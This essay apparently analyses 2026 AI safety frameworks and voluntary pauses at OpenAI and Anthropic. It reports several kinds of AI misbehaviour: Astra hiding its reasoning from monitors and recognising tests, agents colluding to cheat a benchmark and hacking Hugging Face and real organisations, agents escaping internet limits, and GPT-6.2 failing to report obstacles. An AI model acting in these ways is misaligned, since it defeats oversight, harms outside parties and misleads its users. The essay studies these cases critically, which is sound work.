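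OpenAI also had Astra secretly solve difficult maths problems during a coding job, choosing problems that Astra could not solve without writing out its reasoning. The result was more reassuring, because a monitor with access to everything always noticed. Astra can apparently hide simple misbehaviour better than misbehaviour that takes long planning.

With more time, testers could have measured these problems more precisely, but not fixed them. OpenAI doesn't know why Astra became so much better at controlling its reasoning, only that the ability grew during reinforcement learning. The company is looking for the cause and for other ways to monitor a model, such as reading the activity inside its network. This research could take a few months or fail.

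### Why OpenAI released Astra anyway

OpenAI's main reason was that Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol in its tests. It also said that most of the worrying results came from tests where staff had told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI added live monitoring of Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers use it with software tools. In its launch post, it called Astra "our most aligned model".

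This reasoning is partly circular. OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring because Astra had behaved well in tests, but a model that recognises tests may behave well only in them, and OpenAI would need good monitoring to find that out. OpenAI had some protection against this problem, because it built several of its tests after Astra had finished training, and monitors that saw both reasoning and actions did much better than those that saw reasoning alone. I therefore put more trust in its claim that Astra was better behaved than Sol on ordinary coding work than in any broader claim about alignment, especially after UK AISI's September result.

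OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. The system card does not give the limit, so outsiders can't yet check whether a later model exceeds it.

80,000 Hours gives a harsher account of the release, and parts of it need correcting. It says Astra could tell it was in a test "around half the time", which matches Apollo's figure for the highest reasoning setting but not the 9.6% in OpenAI's replay of coding jobs. It correctly says that Astra wrote much less after learning that somebody was reading its reasoning, but omits that OpenAI had ordered an attack and that a fuller monitor caught it. Its claim about what the testers told OpenAI is stronger than either UK AISI's or Apollo's caveat. UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but had not tested whether it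 succeeded and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

### When tests caused the harm

In the summer of 2026, tests of hacking skill did damage outside the laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, shared an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. The attack on Hugging Face was part of this effort. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026).

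UK AISI had its own incident less than two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it. That person refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

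Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

UK AISI's explanation of its incident does not mention a deadline. Staff had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the companies' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going out of bounds, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. No monitor was watching the exercise live. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but UK AISI concedes that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet for anything else.

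Poor containment was the most direct cause. Haste may have contributed indirectly, because UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". But its staff could have been using outdated precautions even if they weren't rushed. UK AISI needed more preparation before the runs began. Longer runs would have made things worse by giving the agents more time on the open internet.

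The fixes are mostly about containment too. UK AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and OpenAI now runs the test from the Hugging Face incident offline. But containment does not explain why the agents were so willing to cheat, and Axios reports that researchers expect better security alone won't be enough as agents improve. To make agents less willing to cheat, companies would have to change how they train models, which leads back to the slow audits METR wants.

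### Is extra time worth more now than in 2023?

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when campaigners first proposed one in 2023, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes the extra year or two he wants could greatly reduce the risk.

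The evidence from 2026 supports the first half of this argument. Nobody could have used the models of early 2023 to study how a thousand agents organise an attack, or how a model shortens its reasoning when it learns of a monitor. One objection is that the models of 2028 will be even better subjects, so the same argument would always favour delaying a slowdown. Amodei's answer depends on models becoming more dangerous as they become more informative to study. He thinks a slowdown is most useful when models are capable enough to show the problems but not yet capable enough for those problems to be catastrophic, and that this period is now and may be short.

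It is harder to say whether a year would be enough. Anthropic's trial of automated alignment research gives some reason for hope, because if agents can do such work, an extra month allows more research than it did in 2023. But the agents in that trial relied on scoring rules that people had written.

Agents should therefore help most with problems where success is easy to score. Monitoring is fairly easy to score, because researchers can instruct a model to misbehave, count how often a monitor catches it and try to improve the figure, as OpenAI did with Astra. But a model could reason openly during the tests and less openly afterwards, so a good score would not prove that the monitor will keep working. Evaluation awareness is harder to score. Researchers have no reliable record of what a model has recognised but not written down, so they have no correct answer to check a new method against.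 With an extra year, they would probably develop better monitors before they developed tests that no model could recognise.

Using AI for this research also requires some trust in the AI. UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. This is encouraging, but the result also came from a simulation. If a model could quietly do poor alignment work and its overseers could not tell this from honest failure, running more copies would not make up for that.

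Pachocki's November proposal is that companies agree not to go beyond a shared level of capability until they can monitor their models better, for example by finding an alternative to reading the models' written reasoning (Exame, 2026). Because nobody knows when that problem will be solved, this condition suits it better than a fixed number of extra weeks would. But companies would have to agree to a wait without knowing how long it would last.

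## What do the companies' own rules allow when time is short or a rival moves first?

Until companies agree on a shared limit, each follows its own safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their duties depend on what rivals do. OpenAI requires safeguards on dangerous models but may lower them if a rival lacks comparable safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to stop unilaterally, and must delay only if it is clearly ahead or its closest rivals are demonstrably careful.

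### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Before 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) drops the low and medium risk levels. The safeguards it requires for High and Critical models must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

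The same version introduces the clause about rivals. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements in that area of capability, such as hacking, if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, with evidence that they are.

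The clause concerns safeguards, so OpenAI couldn't cite it as a reason to skip tests. But weaker safeguards take less time to build and check. The Decoder noted that the clause appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. A poorly protected rival model could therefore make OpenAI's planned safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI having to announce that it had lowered its requirements. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for major releases, so an attentive reader might still notice.

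The framework leaves the amount of testing mostly to judgement. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, which OpenAI favours partly because it now releases models more often. OpenAI does slower work, such as trials with experts, if the advisory group asks for it. Outside testing depends on whether OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and whether it is "available and feasible".

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI has to set a target for how well each safeguard must perform. But it sets those targets case by case, and can set them as a launch approaches.

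### A rule that OpenAI had left unfinished

The framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The length of the halt therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI can write a standard and satisfy it.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that expects fast progress has good reason to write its rules for the next level early, but OpenAI was still writing them when the model was already in development and customers were waiting for it.

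The rewrite could keep, tighten or remove the clause about rivals. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and a list of stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

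Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It gave up the promise because it expected this problem, though it concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

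GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher capability threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The company faced this problem that month. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it changed the policy. It may be true both that Anthropic loosened the rule just as it was about to apply, as a critic could say, and that the rule had begun to distort the company's judgement, as a defender could say.

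Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic takes "significant responsibility" for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is to blame for the impression that it could not change its commitments.

His defence is accurate, but having the right to change a promise is different from writing a condition into it. The old wording would have required Anthropic to stop first and then explain publicly why it was amending the rule, while the new wording allows it to carry on without amending anything. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the change among several signs that Anthropic is acting like its competitors.

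### When Anthropic still has to wait

The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has two clauses that can require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic must delay development and release if it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. This duty ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

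Neither clause applies when the companies are close together and at least one of them is careless or secretive, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic has said since April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and in its current policy it promises to "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how long a lead must be to count as significant. American frontier companies are usually at most a few months apart, which might or might not qualify. Clear evidence about a rival's unreleased models is also hard to find. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies and will have to use its best judgement.

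Uncertainty about rivals therefore has different effects at the two companies. If OpenAI can't find out how well a rival protects its models, it can't confirm that the rival is careless, so its full requirements stay in place. But neither clause obliges Anthropic to wait if it can't find out whether it is ahead or whether its rivals are careful. Companies keep so much about their unreleased models secret that the default matters more than the exceptions.

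*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended share sale filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy lets it declare the threshold met when it expects progress to double, before any single model has shown it.

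The first half of the lead clause may therefore apply if one of those future models is imminent. The second half still requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic itself decides whether each half applies, though METR had thought it plausible that the threshold was crossed earlier.

The declaration somewhat supports the argument about incentives, since Anthropic admitted to crossing a threshold once doing so no longer risked an automatic pause. But it made the admission to investors, and its legal duty not to mislead them may have mattered more than the new policy.

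Amodei makes a broader promise of his own in his November essay, where he writes of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. The policy has no procedure for finding out either, so the promise depends on one person changing his mind under heavy commercial pressure.

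### Who decides, and what the public learns

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have separate frameworks, so these terms do not apply to them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum testing time | None | None |
| Use inside the company | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier; Critical models need safeguards during development | Covers models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones |
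| Effect of a rival's behaviour | Carelessness can permit weaker safeguards | A clear lead, or careful rivals, can require a delay |
| Who approves going ahead | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; also the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the comparison with rivals plays a major role |
| Publication | OpenAI must announce that it has lowered its requirements | Anthropic must explain the comparison in a risk report, which it may redact |

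The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out Anthropic's policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Their approval matters most when Anthropic argues that its models add little risk because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about its competitors, how this affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. OpenAI has to explain less and needs fewer people to agree, but unlike Anthropic, it must prove that it is still safer than the rival it cites.

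Anthropic's rules allow it to explain a decision after making it. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each model. If a model used only in-house is unusually risky, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish an analysis, and staff can use the model in the meantime. If outside experts review a risk report, they receive it within a week of the Board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come five weeks after the chief executive has approved the company's plans. Anthropic says it may later require the review to finish before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

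Rules about time can also cause haste if they set deadlines for testers. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late and found that the extra days had improved the tests, according to Anthropic (2026). It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" attempts to draw out a model's full ability. A minimum testing period, such as three weeks before staff may use a new model, would protect testers' time.

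Both companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic went through five versions of its rules between 24 February and 8 July. Its Board must approve each version after consulting the Trust, but Anthropic can publish a new one on the day it takes effect. Another may be coming, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering changes to keep humans in control of frontier development.

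### The case for conditional rules

The argument for taking rivals into account is strongest when the risk is misuse. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack and OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95 of them. If another company offers an equally capable model without safeguards, most of those 95 can use that model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent few attacks, while still annoying honest customers and slowing its launches.

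This reasoning works for misuse, because an attacker can use one model in place of another, but not for accidents. Two companies with poorly contained agents have two chances of a disaster, and carelessness at a rival would not have made the break-in at Hugging Face any less harmful. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase should account for this difference, if the company applies it honestly. Anthropic's policy covers misuse and loss of control together, although the comparison with rivals is much more persuasive for misuse.

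Anthropic argues that it needs to stay at the frontier to do safety research and influence governments. The benefit of staying there is smaller if little of its research computing goes to safety, as in the one week it has reported on. But a company that stops can no longer set an example, and its customers may move to a developer that tests less.

Finally, a conditional promise may be easier to believe. If everyone expects a company to abandon an absolute promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep, the promise gives rivals little reason to hold back. Rivals might take a conditional promise more seriously, provided they could tell when its conditions were met.

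### How one breach could loosen two sets of rules

Suppose two companies, A and B, have rules like OpenAI's, and each has safeguards that score 80 out of 100. If B breaks its rule and drops to 50, A may drop to 51, because it must remain more protective than B. A's drop doesn't permit B to go lower, since A is still ahead. B's breach has then reduced protection by 30 points at B and by up to 29 at A. If B later repairs its safeguards, A no longer has a justification for its lower ones, but OpenAI's clause sets no deadline for A to restore them.

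The outcome is worse if the companies misjudge each other. Suppose each sees only part of the other's safeguards and scores them 10 points too low. Each then treats that gap as proof that the other's safeguards are not comparable, and lowers its own to one point above the score it gave the other.

| Step | A's safeguards | B's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 80 |
| A believes B is at 70 | 71 | 80 |
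| B believes A is at 61 | 71 | 62 |
| A believes B is at 52 | 53 | 62 |
| B believes A is at 43 | 53 | 44 |

After four moves, both companies have much weaker safeguards than when they began, though neither has cheated and each sincerely believes it is the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, and its duty to announce each change would give the other company a chance to object. But a company in a hurry would be checking its rival's safeguards from outside, with a commercial interest in finding them weak.

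Rules like Anthropic's can fail without anyone lowering a score. Suppose companies A and B are level, and each must be careful only while it has strong evidence that the other is. Both stay bound as long as both publish convincing evidence. If B then redacts so much that A can no longer judge, A's duty lapses, even if B is as careful as ever. Once A relaxes its precautions, B's duty lapses too. Neither is then required to restore its precautions first, although either could choose to.

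Anthropic's duty to match its rivals requires strong evidence about every rival with highly capable models, which is harder to get when there are more of them. If there were four and each had an independent 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all four did would be 41%. Some of the evidence might also be worthless. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find difficult to game if they wanted to.

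The example leaves out public pressure, laws and the companies' own employees, any of which could stop safeguards from weakening. It also assumes that companies lower their safeguards whenever their rules allow it, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken precautions that no rival had matched. The main danger arises when leaders want to move faster and need a reason that is valid under their own rules.

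### Has either company used its clause?

OpenAI is not known to have announced that it lowered its requirements because of a rival. The clause that allows this requires an announcement, so the lack of one is fairly good evidence that the company has not formally used the clause. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing its own tests and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group's ordinary comparison with other companies' models is harder for outsiders to see, and it could have influenced a decision without any announcement.

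Anthropic's lead clause came closest to applying in November. According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold when it filed on the 10th. Twenty days later, Amodei announced the pretraining delay as a voluntary step towards the law he wants, which suggests he did not think the clause required it. OpenAI had paused most work on its most capable models in September without a matching promise from any rival, and says the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard. It now wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

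## When have companies held back on their own, and what did it cost?

OpenAI's September pause was one of at least eleven delays or restrictions that leading AI companies announced in 2026. No law required any of them, although OpenAI's own framework called for stronger safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can count only the delays that companies announce, and most of the dates and reasons in the table come from the companies.

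| When | Company | What it held back | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking skill | February to June, by Amodei's count | Unclear | Fable 5, a similar model, on general release from 9 June |
| August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier training environments | Break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Unclear | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
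| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | More secure systems | Work resumed in stages |
| August | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical hacking ability | 27 days from warning to release | Adequate safeguards | Limited release on 3 September |
| By mid-September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
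| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Agents that got round restrictions | Under eight weeks | Confidence in new safeguards | Training resumed without internet access |
| September | OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Permanent | None | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| September | Google | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | At least four weeks | Unclear | Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
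| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Start planned for January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weak safeguards against misuse | Open-ended | Better detection of misuse | In force on 30 November |
| November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capabilities research | Risk of runaway self-improvement | 14 days per model | End of the 14 days | In force on 30 November |

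### The delays before November

Anthropic held Mythos back longer than any other model that eventually reached the public in some form. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, reports that Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. It also reports that a group on the chat service Discord got access on the first day anyway. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says the delay began in February, two months before the restricted release.

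OpenAI's August pause applied to only some of its work. The company said it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Work on Astra could resume once it met the new security rules, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

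At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Earlier that month, the company had seemed to be carrying on as usual. An AI analyst told Axios that it would be notable if everyone except Anthropic slowed down (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A few days later, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The pause was therefore probably under way, or had only just ended, when people were criticising Anthropic for not pausing.

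Less is known about the delays at Meta and Google. In September, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access on 30 September, Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Four weeks later, Mowshowitz described the model as still in its evaluation period. Companies also launch products to a few customers first for commercial reasons, so Argon's restricted access is weak evidence that Google gave anything up for safety.

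OpenAI's September pause went much further than its August one. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that it covered all other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. The report attributed the pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions in a training run on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites in the summer. OpenAI had announced the pause by 25 September. On 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) called it brief and reported that training had "only recently" resumed. The pause could have lasted seven weeks, which is longer than the delay Amodei calls "very substantial".

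Companies keep some models in-house without announcing a delay. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2", which was stronger than its public models and which it had no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detected increases in ability. A company that keeps such a model in-house loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one, so this kind of restraint does little to slow a race towards self-improvement.

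### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Anthropic's latest delay starts earlier in development. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It wanted partly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

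If the delay is exactly six weeks and the new start date is in January, Anthropic had planned to begin on 20 November at the earliest, so the delay had lasted at most ten days when Amodei announced it. He wrote "at least" six weeks, so the original date may have been earlier in November.

The decision was at least five weeks old. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. The headline is misleading, because the company had postponed the start of a training run, not stopped one. The essay added alignment as a reason for the delay and presented the delay as a step towards pacing the whole industry.

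Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had already released its most powerful models so far, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, with Mythos restricted to vetted organisations, so the pause affects later models. Scripps News reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, but gives no figure for the cost.

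The third step is the 14-day wait before staff may use a new frontier model in research on more capable ones, though they may use it immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. The wait is meant to let people study a model before they use it to help build its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

How much the rule delays Anthropic's research depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model made research 10% faster, staff could do in 12.7 days what takes 14 days with the old one, so the wait would set them back 1.3 days. If it doubled the speed of research, the wait would set them back seven days. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model is a small improvement, but more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow down.

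Two weeks is a short time for the study the rule is meant to allow. METR called its 15 days with o3 and o4-mini a relatively short time, and UK AISI reported its most worrying result about Astra 25 days after the model's release. Anthropic can start testing before training ends, but a problem that appears only in the finished model may take longer than two weeks to find and understand.

Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work. A project to stop a model from cheating on its training tasks makes the model better behaved, but probably also more capable, because it has to learn to solve the tasks properly. Staff who wanted to use a new model early could describe such a project as safety work. Tech Trenches compares the rule to written instructions that its author's coding agents sometimes ignore, and prefers controls built into the software. Embedded evaluators could check how staff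 used a model during the 14 days if Anthropic gave them the records.

Moving staff is likely to slow the next model less visibly. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams, before it announced the transfer of more than 100 others. The second group includes some senior technical leaders, who are hard to replace quickly. The transfers could slow capabilities work even after pretraining begins.

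Some of the new safety work will also outlast the delay. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, although the count gives little idea of their severity. Before using major changes to its algorithms in training, it is also checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI noticed that kind of problem in Astra during reinforcement learning, when it was harder to undo.

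Anthropic still sells its existing models, and it can still use older ones for capabilities research and prepare the postponed training run. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, described the company's position to CNBC as "pacing, not pausing", according to Freedom Bunker.

### Did Anthropic really delay anything?

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen its original training schedule, and outsiders may not learn when pretraining starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time to train them further, as part of its normal cycle. A critic on X quoted by Freedom Bunker suspected that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint.

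Anthropic is unlikely to have invented a delay that it disclosed in its prospectus, and even Tech Trenches, which is sceptical of the company's motives, accepts that the schedule changed. But the prospectus is weaker evidence of why. A company that was already behind schedule could use the extra weeks for security work and describe the whole delay as a safety measure. Another commenter thought a fake pause would tempt someone inside the company to expose it. That is plausible if the company lied outright, but less so if it only overstated the role of safety in a decision made for several reasons.

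Computing records would help show how much time Anthropic lost to the delay. If it had reserved chips for pretraining in late November and then used them for something else, it gave up a start date it could have met. If the data or the code wasn't ready by then, it lost less than six weeks.

### Incident or precaution?

Three of the delays came after models had already acted outside their permitted limits: OpenAI's training pauses in August and September, and Anthropic's pause of some tests and training environments. Such pauses are easier to justify to staff and investors because the harm has already happened and reporters will ask what the company is doing about it.

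Three other decisions to hold back followed test results. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in internal tests. The GPT-6.1 decision is the most impressive of the three because OpenAI gave up a planned launch even though the model had not been involved in a public accident.

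Amodei presents the November steps as purely preventive, but they came just after a summer of incidents at Anthropic. The company disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had got into outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. It seems fair to call the delay preventive for the next model, but Anthropic might not have raised its standard without those incidents.

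The Meta and Google cases are harder to classify. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Meta reported on 5 August that a Muse model had hacked another company during a misconfigured test. On 18 September, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Meta's delay became public about six weeks after its incident, and Google restricted Argon 12 days after disclosing the hacks. The companies may have been responding to these incidents, but the timing does not prove it.

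### What changed during the delays?

The August pause changed how OpenAI trains its models. The company moved work to more secure systems and added monitoring that increases the computing needed for the riskiest work by about 20%. Brockman later said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" so that engineers could work on securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. By mid-September, OpenAI was also writing a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run it expected to improve a model substantially, according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Altman said the older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and paid too little attention to their development.

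These changes were substantial, but about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got round the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI then took the simpler step of cutting off the models' internet access altogether. The August pause may have prevented other incidents, but it did not make OpenAI's containment reliable.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows less clearly what extra time can achieve. The model did not reliably stay within its instructions, and Bloomberg reports a second complaint, that it did not communicate well enough with users about what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after news of the cancellation. If the extra time had solved both problems, the new model should have been clearly better on both.

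GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment results are similar to those of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, according to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. However, GPT-6.2 more often fails to report obstacles it has met, and it shows more evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on these omissions, which it calls "blocker deception". If an agent can't run a test and doesn't report that, the user will think the work is safer than it is. This is similar to the second complaint about GPT-6.1.

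GPT-6.2 may be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, the shelved model, and still be slightly worse than GPT-6 at reporting obstacles. Outsiders can't check, because they have no comparable set of results for GPT-6.1. Most likely, OpenAI used the time to get back to roughly the standard of alignment it had already accepted in September. It also improved the product, and its launch post promised better results on demanding tasks with less text generated, and therefore at a lower cost. Some of the 50 days may have gone to that work instead of safety.

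The similar scores are also less reassuring because evaluation awareness increased. That problem remained after seven more weeks, as one would expect if solving it requires a new method.

It is too early to judge Anthropic's November delay. The restricted clusters and repaired software should make theft harder. Nobody will know whether the extra weeks improved the next model's alignment until it has been trained, and even then nobody can compare it with the model Anthropic would have trained in November.

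### What did the delays cost?

OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, but it is not reported to have given a figure. It made the claim in its essay arguing for shared standards, and a high cost helped that argument. The claim is still plausible, because OpenAI cancelled its planned October release and had no replacement for GPT-6 Astra until 17 November.

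The August pause probably disrupted OpenAI's research less than its name suggests. Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, so research as a whole had not stopped. But small experiments can't replace a very large training run, and researchers may have run more of them partly because the large runs were on hold. The figure therefore doesn't measure how far the pause set back OpenAI's next model.

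Some drawbacks continue after a pause ends. The 20% surcharge for monitoring applies only to the work the new system covers. If that work takes up a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the total bill rises by 5%. OpenAI says it won't charge customers for this. Training without internet access may also make it harder to teach agents tasks that depend on live websites, although OpenAI could build copies of some sites for practice.

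The only estimate of what Anthropic lost by holding back Mythos comes from Amodei, who claimed in October that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, after the restriction had ended. A late launch could have contributed by giving rivals time to catch up, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other causes Mowshowitz suggests, including customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models, Fable's problems with data retention, the strength of Astra and the time of year.

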